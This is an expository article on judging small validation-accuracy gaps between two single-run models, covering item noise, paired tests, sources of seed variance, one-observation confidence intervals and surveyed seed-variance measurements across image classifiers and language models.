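# Small validation-accuracy gaps between two models trained once each, when the seed-to-seed variance is unknown

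## What a single-run accuracy gap measures

Classifiers are programs that sort inputs such as photographs into categories. Researchers usually compare them by accuracy, the share of examples they label correctly. Training involves chance, so training twice in the same way gives two models with slightly different accuracies. Repeating the training would show how much accuracy varies by chance, but training is expensive and most people don't repeat it. Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, sampled papers from leading software-engineering, AI and systems conferences. Only about a fifth of those that trained deep-learning systems had repeated identical runs to measure this variation. Readers of the others often see a lead of a few tenths of a point with no record of how much the score varies between identical runs.

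A run is one complete training of a model. A recipe is everything that defines the training procedure except the random seed: the architecture, the data, the optimiser and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). The seed is the number that fixes the random choices within a run. An epoch is one pass through the training data. Developers usually measure accuracy after every epoch on a validation set, which they keep out of training but use to make decisions. They are supposed to leave a separate test set alone until those decisions are made. Most experiments on seed variance score models on a test set. The noise is calculated the same way for both sets, but the distinction matters once someone has used the scores to choose something.

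Suppose a developer trains two image classifiers, A and B, once each for 100 epochs and scores every epoch on the same 10,000 validation images. At their best epochs, A classifies 9,440 images correctly (94.4%) and B classifies 9,480 correctly (94.8%), a gap of 40 images.

That gap is 0.4 percentage points (pp), the difference between the two percentages. It is also a relative rise in accuracy of 0.42 per cent (40 out of 9,440) and a relative fall in errors of 7.1 per cent (40 out of 560). All three figures correctly describe the same 40 images, so "7% fewer errors" is no better supported than "0.4 points more accurate", even though it sounds like a larger improvement.

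### Three questions about 40 images

Model B classified 40 more of these validation images correctly than the other model did, and that difference needs no estimating. Few people want to know only this, because validation images usually stand in for images that nobody has collected yet. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a driving-theory test with a published list of questions as an exception, where the specific items are what matter.

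Someone about to ship one of the two models needs to know which would do better on new images of the same kind. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) gives the example of a company that trains a classifier for blood cells and sells it inside an instrument. The weights never change after that, so it doesn't matter to the buyer whether another seed would have given a worse classifier. The company can still be misled by item noise, the error from measuring accuracy on a finite sample of examples.

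Sometimes the question is which recipe is better on average over seeds. Dietterich's example is a mail program that trains a junk filter on each user's messages. The vendor is choosing a learning procedure that will run many times, and the performance of any one trained filter is only a sample of what that procedure does. A lucky or unlucky seed can therefore mislead the vendor, in addition to item noise. Dietterich concluded that a statistical test for this question has to involve running the learning algorithm several times.

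The claim that "method B improves accuracy" is about a training recipe. People who adopt method B will train new models with new seeds, and most will never use the weights that were evaluated. Yet the evidence for such a claim is often one trained model per method.

The three questions fit into one line of algebra. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, write the score of a run as a recipe average, plus a shift due to the seed, plus an error due to the finite set of items. They work with a ranking score called AUROC, but accuracy splits in the same way. Subtracting A's score from B's gives

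> gap = (difference between recipe averages) + (difference in seed shifts) + (difference in item errors)

The left-hand side, 0.4 pp, answers the first question. The sum of the first two terms on the right answers the shipping question, because a trained model's underlying accuracy (its accuracy on unlimited fresh data) is its recipe's average plus its own seed shift. The first term alone answers the recipe question. One run per model gives only the sum of all three unknown terms.

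A larger validation set shrinks the item errors, but Knopov and Shvai show that it doesn't reduce the underlying seed variance (how much underlying accuracy varies from seed to seed). Only averaging over more runs reduces its effect. Wang points out that scoring repeatedly on the same questions never reveals the noise that came from picking those questions. If the 10,000 images happen to include unusually many that suit recipe B, B will benefit in every rerun. Many runs on one shared validation set therefore show which recipe is better on average *on that set*. Knopov and Shvai think this is usually what people comparing models on a benchmark want to know, which seems right, but it is a narrower claim than saying which recipe is better on new images.

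A wider claim is that B would win with a different training set. Seed variance leaves out the effect of changing the data, because a recipe as defined here includes its data. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) retrained models on resampled training data and found that this moved the scores more than any other source of variation they tried. Varying the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance.

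### Item noise and the binomial standard error

Suppose a model has a probability p of labelling a fresh image correctly, and the n validation images are independent draws from the population of interest. The number it gets right then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The standard error of the measured accuracy, meaning its typical distance from p, is

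> √( p(1 − p) / n )

Because p is unknown, the standard error is estimated using the measured accuracy. For model A, this gives √(0.944 × 0.056 / 10,000) = 0.0023, or 0.23 pp. For B, it gives 0.22 pp. On another equally good sample of 10,000 images, each model could easily have classified about 20 more or 20 fewer correctly. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so reducing A's to 0.1 pp would take about 53,000 images.

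Bouthillier and colleagues compared this formula with the spread they observed when they resampled the data on three classification tasks, and the two agreed reasonably well. The formula requires independent draws. If the validation images come in clusters, such as frames from the same few videos, the true spread is wider than the formula gives. The formula also requires that the model was chosen without looking at these images. Taking the best of 100 epochs breaks that condition and biases both scores up a little, which the standard error doesn't account for.

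The binomial formula's 0.23 pp describes how much one fixed model's accuracy would vary across new samples of images. It does not measure the seed-to-seed spread, which is how much accuracy varies when the model is retrained with different seeds and tested on the same validation set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that the binomial formula overstated the variance between seeds by a factor of about 2.5 for one standard training recipe.

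### Why a shared validation set changes the sum

Given a standard error for each model, the textbook next step is to combine them as if the scores were independent, which gives √(0.23² + 0.22²) = 0.32 pp. The gap of 0.4 pp would then be 1.25 standard errors, well below the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

But A and B were tested on the same images. Some images are blurred, oddly cropped or wrongly labelled, and most models fail on them. If the sample contains unusually many of these images, both scores drop and the gap hardly changes. Wang compares this to exam results, where a ten-point lead means more if both students sat the same exam than if one of them sat last year's. The variance of the gap is the variance of A's score plus the variance of B's score minus twice their covariance, and the calculation that assumes independence sets that covariance to zero.

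Experiments with image classifiers show how strongly two models' mistakes are correlated. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained many copies of a small network that gets 90% of test images right. Two copies gave different labels on only 10.7% of images, including images where both were wrong in different ways. If their mistakes were independent, exactly one copy would be right on 18% of images (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so their mistakes overlap heavily. The overlap is probably somewhat smaller between models trained with different recipes than between two runs of one recipe, but those models are still tested on the same difficult images.

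Dietterich lists the independence assumption among the faults of the simple two-proportion test and gives a correction. The standard error of the gap should be the square root of the number of discordant examples, those that exactly one of the two models gets right, divided by n. If A and B failed independently, there would be about 1,020 discordant images, which gives the same 0.32 pp as before. If there are only 500, the standard error is 0.22 pp and the same 40-image gap is 1.8 standard errors. The developer has to keep both models' predictions for each image, because the number of discordant images can't be calculated from the two accuracies alone.

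Pairing also makes a large difference on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, where Wang puts the standard error of a typical gap at 6 pp without pairing and 4 pp with it. So treating the scores as independent usually makes the evidence for a gap look weaker than it is, at least for the shipping question. Pairing doesn't help with the recipe question, because it compares two models that already exist and doesn't account for how their scores would vary with other seeds.

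### Where seed variance comes from

A seed starts the pseudo-random number generator that the training program uses throughout the run. The generator's output determines the network's initial weights, how the training examples are shuffled into batches, and how each image is altered for data augmentation, such as by flipping or cropping. Many recipes also use it for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step.

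The seed does not control all the randomness in a training run. A graphics processor adds numbers in parallel, in whatever order the threads finish, and because computers round after each addition, the order affects the last digits. The libraries also time several algorithms for the same operation at the start of a run and keep the fastest, which may differ between runs.

Summers and Dinneen tested whether each source of randomness contributes its own portion of the variance, with the initial weights contributing most. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They varied one source at a time, held the others fixed, and trained 100 models for each condition. In another experiment, they kept every source fixed and changed one weight in the first layer of the untrained network by a single bit, the smallest step the number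 format allows. In their example, −0.0066514308 became −0.0066514313.

| What differed between the 100 runs | Standard deviation of test accuracy (pp) | Images on which two runs disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the training data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Low-level GPU library only | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
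| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Changing a single bit produced nearly as much variation as all the sources together. If the variances of the first four sources had simply added, the standard deviation with all four active would have been about 0.47 pp, but it was 0.26 pp.

This happens because training amplifies small differences. Each update depends on the current weights, so a tiny difference in one weight slightly changes the next update, which changes the one after that. In one pair of runs, the accuracies were 0.18 pp apart after the first epoch, 2.33 pp after the second and 10.42 pp after the third, but they finished close together, at 90.0% and 90.12%. Linear models, which have a single best solution to converge to, all made identical predictions after a one-bit change. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back.

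Other work supports the result but also shows its limits. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 and found that, after 128 epochs, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for entirely different seeds. In short trainings, the change had noticeably less effect than a new seed. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that a tiny perturbation reliably separates two runs if it comes early, that the effect fades quickly as training goes on, and that networks which start from pre-trained weights are far more stable. Different sources of randomness also do not always produce nearly equal variation. For an image-generating model, *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports that single sources reproduced between 51% and 77% of the full standard deviation, though their effects still overlapped instead of adding up.

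When an ordinary classifier is trained from scratch for a long time, it makes little sense to attribute a lucky score to any one random choice. Fixing one or two of these choices will not reduce the variation that the others cause.

### What fixing the seed does

Many developers set the seed to a constant such as 0 or 42 and assume this takes care of the randomness. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) reviewed 85 language-processing papers that mention random seeds and found that 24 relied on a single fixed seed, a use he classes as risky.

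Fixing the seed may not make a run repeatable. Pham and colleagues trained one image classifier 16 times on the same hardware and software with every seed fixed, and GPU-level effects alone made the accuracies range from 77.3% to 80.2%. Developers can switch off most of these effects, but the code then runs more slowly. Summers and Dinneen put the slowdown at around 15% for the library they used.

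Suppose the developer fixes the seed, and model B now scores 94.8% every time. This is useful for finding bugs and for letting others check the number, but it doesn't show whether 94.8% is typical of recipe B. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reports 186 experiments, each run with 100 different seeds, and describes a recipe's performance as a distribution rather than a single value. Rerunning with the same seed gives the same point from that distribution each time, and that point may be near the middle or in a tail.

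Giving A and B the same seed does not help much either. If changing one bit in one weight is enough to change the outcome of training, changing the architecture or learning rate surely is too. The seed may still affect both models in similar ways if training is very short or both start from the same pre-trained weights. Otherwise, seed 0 under recipe A and seed 0 under recipe B are, for practical purposes, two separate random draws.

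## What one run per model can and cannot prove

Suppose the developer first wants to know only which recipe scores higher on average over seeds on these 10,000 validation images. Let δ be the difference between the recipes' average accuracies. If both recipes have a seed standard deviation of σ and the two runs are independent, their variances add, so the gap between the runs varies around δ with a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The developer observed a gap of 0.4 pp but doesn't know δ or σ.

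### Why two scores contain no estimate of their own spread

To estimate the seed-to-seed variance σ², statisticians take several runs of one recipe, add up the squared distances of their accuracies from the mean, and divide by the number of runs minus one. With a single run, the mean is that run's own accuracy, so the sum and the divisor are both zero, and 0/0 has no value. Student's t-test, the standard test for comparing averages, needs this estimate, so it is undefined for a single observation, as *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023) points out.

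The standard deviation of the two scores, 94.4% and 94.8%, is 0.28 pp, but this doesn't isolate seed noise because it includes any real difference between the recipes. The scores are consistent with a real difference of 0.4 pp and almost no seed noise. They are also consistent with two equally good recipes and a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 0.3 pp, since two such runs would differ by at least 0.4 pp about 35% of the time.

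Researchers commonly accept any gap above some threshold, which Bouthillier and colleagues note is often implicit. Suppose the rule is to call a gap real if it is at least 0.4 pp in either direction. When two recipes have the same average accuracy, this rule gives a false positive 0.5% of the time if σ is 0.1 pp, 16% if σ is 0.2 pp, 57% if σ is 0.5 pp and 78% if σ is 1 pp. Raising the threshold to 1 pp helps, but the false-positive rate is still 48% if σ is 1 pp. For any fixed threshold, the false-positive rate rises with σ, and the rule is already useless once σ is about as large as the threshold.

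The t-test doesn't need a threshold in percentage points because it compares the difference with the noise in the data. It gives the same result whether the developer enters the gap as 0.4 pp, 0.004 or 40 images. No test with this property can work on a single gap. A change of units can turn any positive number into any other, so the test must treat every lead for B alike, whether it is one image or a thousand, and its result can depend only on which model is ahead. When the recipes are equally good, B is ahead half the time, so a test that declares B better whenever B leads has a false-positive rate of at least 50%. The only way to keep the rate down to 5% is never to declare a difference, which leaves the test with no power, meaning no chance of detecting a difference that exists.

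Gerard (2026), in *Constructing and extending n=1 Bayesian confidence intervals for location parameters*, reaches a similar result by a different method. He starts from prior beliefs that favour no particular scale and updates them on one observation. The update does not change the beliefs about the ratio of the true mean to the noise, which is what a significance test is about.

### A confidence interval from one observation

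Some tests have power even with one run per model and an unknown variance. Statisticians have known since the 1960s that one observation from a normal distribution (the bell curve) is enough for a valid confidence interval for the mean, even if the variance is unknown. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. Portnoy (2019), in *Invariance, Optimality, and a 1-Observation Confidence Interval for a Normal Mean*, recalls that Charles Stein presented this result to a class at Stanford in 1965 as "an amusing problem".

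For an observation x, the 95% interval is

> x ± 9.68 × |x|

where |x| is the size of x without its sign. The multiplier comes from a formula that Rodríguez, in *Confidence Intervals From One Observation*, derives and credits to the engineer Robert Machol. For a multiplier t, the chance that the interval misses the mean is never more than

> Φ((t + 1)k) − Φ((t − 1)k), with k = √( ln((t + 1)/(t − 1)) / (2t) )

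Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For t = 9.68, k is 0.1035 and the bound is Φ(1.105) − Φ(0.898) = 0.05. Rodríguez himself gives the 90% interval, whose multiplier is 5.

The interval works because it misses the true mean only when x is close to zero, between about −0.12 and +0.09 times the mean with this multiplier. If the noise is much smaller than the mean, x is almost never that far from the mean. If the noise is much larger, x varies so widely that it rarely falls in this narrow range. A miss is most likely when the noise is about as large as the mean, and even then the chance is 5%.

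The gap between A and B is a single observation with mean δ, so the interval applies to it if the seed effects are roughly normal. The interval is 0.4 ± 3.87 pp, or −3.5 pp to +4.3 pp. This is valid but useless to the developer, who presumably never thought that the recipes differed by more than 4 points. The interval extends 9.68 times the distance from x to zero in both directions, so it contains zero whatever the gap is and can never be used to detect a difference between the recipes.

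Choosing a differently shaped interval doesn't help. Gerard studies a version centred on x/2, which for this gap runs from −3.7 pp to +4.1 pp. *Some Theorems on Optimality of a Single Observation Confidence Interval* (Portnoy, 2017) considers intervals that respect changes of unit and sign, all of which run from one fixed multiple of x to another. Such an interval always contains zero if the multiples have opposite signs, and never does if both are positive, so in the second case it is wrong whenever the recipes are equal.

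A test can have power if the developer brings in a number from outside. Rodríguez shows that the interval remains valid if its width depends on the distance from x to any constant a chosen in advance, instead of the distance to zero:

> x ± 9.68 × |x − a|

Suppose the developer had predicted a gap of 0.4 pp before training. With a = 0.4, the interval excludes zero whenever the observed gap is between about 0.36 and 0.45 pp. If the recipes are equal, the gap falls in that range at most 5% of the time, whatever σ is. If the true difference is 0.4 pp and σ is only 0.02 pp, it falls there about 86% of the time. The test is therefore valid, but it has high power only when the developer predicts the gap accurately and the noise is very small. It is also a strange test, since a lead of 2 pp would not count as significant. Choosing a = 0.4 after seeing the gap would invalidate the test.

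A single observation x also gives an upper limit on the noise. By Rodríguez's calculation, the range from 0 to 17|x| contains the standard deviation at least 95% of the time. For a gap of 0.4 pp, the 95% upper limits are 6.8 pp for the gap's standard deviation and 4.8 pp for σ. The range starts at zero, so it doesn't rule out negligible noise. A lower limit above zero requires knowing in advance how large the true difference could be relative to the noise.

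### The break-even standard deviation

It is more useful to ask how small σ would have to be for the gap to count as significant. If δ is zero, the gap varies around zero with a standard deviation of √2 × σ. A gap d is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 of these standard deviations from zero:

> d > 1.96 × √2 × σ, or equivalently σ < d / 2.77

The break-even standard deviation, d/2.77, comes from setting the number of runs to one in a formula that Bouthillier and colleagues give for comparing averages over several runs.

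| Gap (pp) | Gap in images out of 10,000 | Break-even standard deviation (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 0.36 |

For models A and B, the break-even value is 0.14 pp, so anyone who calls their gap significant is assuming that retraining typically moves the score by less than about 14 images in 10,000. The two scores can't confirm this assumption, but other people's repeated runs of similar recipes can make it more or less believable. For instance, the small CIFAR-10 network that Summers and Dinneen retrained had a standard deviation of 0.26 pp, well above the break-even value.

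If the recipes have different seed standard deviations, σ is the square root of the average of their variances. A developer who decided before training to test only whether B is better can use 1.645 instead of 1.96, which raises the break-even value for this gap to 0.17 pp. Both break-even values apply to average performance on this validation set, not on new images. A σ above the break-even value doesn't show that the recipes are equal, only that seed noise could plausibly account for the gap.

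### What the gap is still evidence for

A noisy gap is an unbiased estimate of δ if neither score was selected for its value. If the developer repeated the comparison many times with new seeds, the average gap would approach δ, however large σ was. Choosing each model's best epoch by validation accuracy biases its score upward, although the two biases may partly cancel in the gap.

The gap is also some evidence about which recipe is better. If B is better, it is more likely than not to come out ahead, because its lead varies symmetrically around a positive number. If the true difference is 0.2 pp, B would win 76% of single comparisons when σ is 0.2 pp and 61% when σ is 0.5 pp. A developer who must choose between two equally expensive recipes, with no other information, should choose the one that scored higher.

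How confident that developer should be depends on σ and on how large real differences usually are. Suppose that real differences between recipes of this kind follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation τ. About two-thirds of them are then smaller than τ. Centring the distribution on zero means that the developer had no reason to favour either recipe before training. Writing s for √2 × σ, Bayes' rule gives

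> chance that B is better = Φ( d × τ / ( s × √(τ² + s²) ) )

If σ is 0.2 pp and τ is 0.3 pp, s is 0.283 and the expression in brackets is 1.03, so the chance that B is better is 85%. Other values of σ and τ give very different answers for the same gap of 0.4 pp:

| Seed standard deviation σ | Real differences usually tiny (τ = 0.1 pp) | Moderate (τ = 0.3 pp) | Large (τ = 1 pp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
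| 0.1 pp | 95% | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.2 pp | 68% | 85% | 91% |
| 0.4 pp | 55% | 63% | 73% |

The right-hand column might be reasonable for comparing two very different architectures. A slight change to a well-tuned learning rate probably belongs in the left-hand column, where a lead of 40 images may identify the better model little more often than a coin toss would.

With a σ of 0.2 pp, the gap is far from significant, since equal recipes would produce one at least this large 16% of the time. Under moderate assumptions, there is still an 85% chance that B is better. The two figures are compatible because the 16% is calculated by assuming the recipes are equal, while the 85% also takes into account how often recipes differ. An 85% chance is good enough for choosing which model to develop further, but it doesn't prove that recipe B is an improvement.

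The same calculation gives a best estimate of δ, the gap multiplied by τ²/(τ² + s²). With σ at 0.2 pp and τ at 0.3 pp, that is 0.21 pp, about half of the observed gap. The larger the noise relative to typical real differences, the more of the gap the developer should attribute to luck.

The developer doesn't know σ but can average over its plausible values. Suppose that 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 pp seem equally likely before training and that τ is 0.3 pp. After the developer sees the gap, the probabilities of these three values of σ are 34%, 36% and 30%. Averaging over them gives an 83% chance that B is better. The gap provides almost no information about σ, so the developer needs other evidence to estimate it.

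### Why gaps that pass a threshold are too large on average

The gap between two single runs is an unbiased estimate of the true difference between the models only for someone who would have looked at it whatever its size. People who see only the gaps that passed some threshold will overestimate the difference on average, because a gap is more likely to pass when luck has made it larger.

Suppose recipe B is truly better by 0.1 pp and the seed-to-seed standard deviation, σ, is 0.2 pp. A gap has to reach 0.55 pp to be significant, so every significant gap is more than five times the true difference. About 6% of comparisons are significant. The average size of their gaps is 0.67 pp, nearly seven times the true difference, and in 16% of them the worse recipe is ahead. The exaggeration is smaller when the true difference is large compared with the noise. If B is truly better by 0.5 pp, 42% of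 comparisons are significant and their average gap is 0.76 pp, about one and a half times the true difference.

Gelman and Carlin (2014) call these two problems Type M errors, for magnitude, and Type S errors, for sign. They recommend calculating the likely size of both for a given study, and say the hardest part is finding a reasonable estimate of the true effect from outside information. The Bayesian calculation has the same difficulty with τ. If researchers write up only the gaps that look worth mentioning, that informal threshold has the same effect as a significance test, and the published gaps will be too large on average, even if the researchers measured every gap honestly.

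Bouthillier and colleagues simulated how often single comparisons lead to the wrong decision. They drew the scores of two algorithms from normal distributions, using variances they had measured on five machine-learning tasks. These variances were larger than seed variance alone because they included the effects of resampling the data and repeating the hyperparameter search. They declared one algorithm better if it led by at least 1.9952 standard deviations, a threshold chosen to match the average size of published improvements on Papers with Code, a website that listed benchmark results. They counted a real difference as meaningful if the better algorithm would win at least 75% of single comparisons.

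With one run per algorithm, the rule produced about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of the meaningful differences. A short calculation gives similar results. The rule's threshold, two standard deviations of a single score, is only 1.41 standard deviations of the gap between two scores, and luck alone produces a lead that large in a given direction about 8% of the time. An algorithm that wins exactly 75% of comparisons has a true lead of just under one standard deviation of a single score, so it falls short of the threshold 77% of the time. Even an algorithm that wins 90% of comparisons falls short 55% of the time.

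Under this rule, the 0.4 pp gap between A and B would pass if the standard deviation were below 0.2 pp, but it would be significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation were below 0.14 pp. A lead of typical published size, from one run per model, is therefore weaker evidence than the usual standard requires. A higher threshold would produce fewer false positives but miss even more real improvements.

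## How large seed variance has turned out to be

The 0.4 pp gap between models A and B is significant only if the seed standard deviation, σ, is below 0.14 pp. One run of each model isn't enough to tell whether it is. But researchers have trained other recipes repeatedly, some of them tens of thousands of times, and a developer can use σ from a recipe similar to those of A and B as an estimate.

### Image classifiers and BERT

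The largest experiments date from 2021 and 2023 and used networks that are small by today's standards. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with up to 10,000 seeds, which was feasible because each run took 30 seconds. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, he fine-tuned (continued training) three networks that others had trained, using 50 seeds for each.

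Jordan trained a similar nine-layer network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths, and trained an ImageNet classifier from scratch 1,000 times. He also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Recipe (older results) | Runs | Evaluation examples | σ (pp) | Range (pp) | Source |
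| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 30-second training | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.23 | 1.82 | Picard |
| CIFAR-10, one-minute training | 500 | 10,000 | 0.20 | 1.27 | Picard |
| ImageNet, three pre-trained networks | 50 each | 50,000 | 0.08–0.11 | 0.37–0.46 | Picard |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 60,000 | 10,000 | 0.56 | 6.6 | Jordan |
| CIFAR-10, 16 epochs | 60,000 | 10,000 | 0.19 | 1.7 | Jordan |
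| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 60,000 | 10,000 | 0.15 | 1.4 | Jordan |
| ImageNet, from scratch | 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.12 | – | Jordan |
| BERT-base on MRPC | 1,000 | 1,725 | 0.80 | – | Jordan |
| BERT-large on MRPC | 1,000 | 1,725 | 2.24 | over 15 | Jordan |

The range depends on the number of runs as well as on σ. If accuracies follow a bell curve with a σ of 0.23 pp, the best and worst of 10,000 runs will be about 1.8 pp apart on average. Picard took his 1.82 pp range as evidence of "black swans", seeds with radically different results, but ordinary seed noise produces about the same range over that many runs. The σ column is therefore the one to use for judging a gap between two runs.

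Jordan's 64-epoch recipe is the closest match to A and B, since it averaged 94.42% on 10,000 images. Its σ is 0.149 pp, just above the break-even value. Two equally good recipes with that σ, trained once each, would differ by at least 0.4 pp about 6% of the time. That rises to 16% with Picard's σ of 0.20 pp and 28% with the 0.26 pp that Summers and Dinneen measured. The gap would therefore not be significant at any of these σ values, all of which come from CIFAR-10.

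### Language-model pretraining

Few people repeat a pretraining run, the long first training of a language model on general text, because it costs so much. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across the seeds of one size. Two of the fifty runs were outliers, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in their training loss. Individual answers were less consistent, with agreement between seeds of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means identical answers.

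Larger models have not reliably shown less seed variance. Allen-Zhu (2025) reports in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, that the initial weights and data order can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points in a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. A 2-point improvement at that scale may therefore be due to the seed alone.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a warm-up on artificial data helps a model with 3 billion parameters. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the warm-up changed the score by between −0.3 and +0.9 points across three seeds, so an experiment with one seed could have shown either a loss or a gain. Without the warm-up, the model's score varied by 1.6 points across seeds. The gains on HellaSwag and LAMBADA were larger and appeared with every seed.

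Averaging over many benchmarks removes some of this noise. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports results for three versions of a 1.6-billion-parameter model. Their scores on a commonsense test ranged over 1.7 points, while their averages over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. But the three versions shared the first 90% of their training and differed only in the data used after that. Kwok and colleagues found that late disturbances affect the final model much less than early ones, so 0.1 points probably understates σ for the full recipe.

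In Part 4.2 of his series, also from 2025, Allen-Zhu used models of up to 8 billion parameters, where one run cost roughly $100,000. He compared a standard architecture with one that had extra connections between neighbouring tokens. For each of four combinations of model size and data, he trained both architectures at two learning rates instead of varying the seed. In all four, both runs with the extra connections had a higher average score on 13 benchmarks than either run without them. If the architectures were equal and the runs independent, this would have a 1 in 6 chance of happening in any one combination and about a 1 in 1,300 chance of happening in all four. The gains were 0.8 to 1.5 points, and a single pair of runs would have been much weaker evidence for them.

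### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models on standard text-understanding tasks with five seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was 4.3 percentage points (variance 18.2) on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and 3.6 points (variance 12.8) on COPA, which asks about causes and effects. No seed, including the popular 42, was consistently best across tasks.

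Very low variance can be a sign of a bug. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), one method scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds because the seed never reached the training code. After the researchers fixed this and retrained five algorithms on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviations ranged from 0.22 pp to more than 1.7 pp.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned large models to reason in Greek and scored them on 1,000 questions in mathematics, commonsense and logic. When accuracy did not improve, they blamed the training data, spent several weeks building five more datasets, and interpreted the differences between the resulting scores without having measured σ. Then they retrained one 35-billion-parameter recipe with only the seed changed, and the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point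 range was larger than every data or recipe effect they had been interpreting, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

The lowest-scoring run failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% for the other two, and its logic score fell by about 20 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that the recipe occasionally fails outright instead of varying symmetrically, though three runs are too few to show how often. A break-even value assumes that scores follow a bell curve, so it would be a poor guide for such a recipe even if σ were known. The behaviour that the training was meant to teach barely varied between runs. All three reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The only accuracy effect that held up was 6.9 points, and it came from comparing 15 separately trained models.

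Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for its own outputs, which are also random. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code this way and found less variation at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared two training methods on questions about images, using the same three seeds for both. The new method led by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points. The standard deviation of those leads was 0.61 points, no smaller than the 0.47 expected from unrelated runs, so sharing seeds did not reduce the noise.

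Even two runs can suggest that seed variance is large. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), two seeds of one recipe differed by up to 2.1 points on most benchmarks and by 4.0 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. *PRIOR* (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to two versions of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, and *SD-Search* (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search engine.

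| Recipe (2025 and 2026) | Runs | Evaluation examples | σ (pp) | Range (pp) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last tenth of pretraining, 1.6B parameters | 3 | average of 10 benchmarks | 0.1 | 0.2 | *Metadata Conditioning* |
| Fine-tuning on RTE | 5 | 277 | 4.3 | – | *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* |
| Five post-training algorithms, 1.5B | 3 each | – | 0.22 to over 1.7 | – | *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* |
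| Fine-tuning to reason in Greek, 35B | 3 | 1,000 | 4.4 | 7.7 | Kirouane and Petrocheilos |
| Reinforcement learning on code, 32B | 3 | – | 0.2–0.5 | – | *Correctness vs Efficiency* |
| Reinforcement learning on code, 7B | 3 | – | 0.7–1.0 | – | *Correctness vs Efficiency* |
| Reinforcement learning on images, 9B | 3 | average of 14 benchmarks | 0.32–0.34 | 0.6 | *Visual Evidence* |
| Reinforcement learning on images, 7B, two starting models | 3 each | 5 benchmarks pooled | 0.19 and 1.08 | – | *PRIOR* |
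| Reinforcement learning with search, 3B | 5 | over 3,000 | 0.6–1.0 | – | *SD-Search* |
| The same models | 5 | 125 | 2.2–2.8 | – | *SD-Search* |

Most of these figures come from three runs, which give only a very rough estimate of σ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for their σ of 4.4. By the same calculation, the interval for the 0.19 in *PRIOR* is 0.10 to 1.2, so its two starting models may not differ in σ at all. Still, only the repeated last tenth of pretraining has a σ below 0.14 pp, so for any of the other recipes a lead of 0.4 pp between single runs would mean very little.

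### Other measures and other amounts of data

A training recipe whose accuracy barely varies across seeds can vary widely on another measure. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. They then measured certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a verification program could prove that no slight change to the pixels would alter the network's answer. Its standard deviation across seeds was 28.9 points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy.

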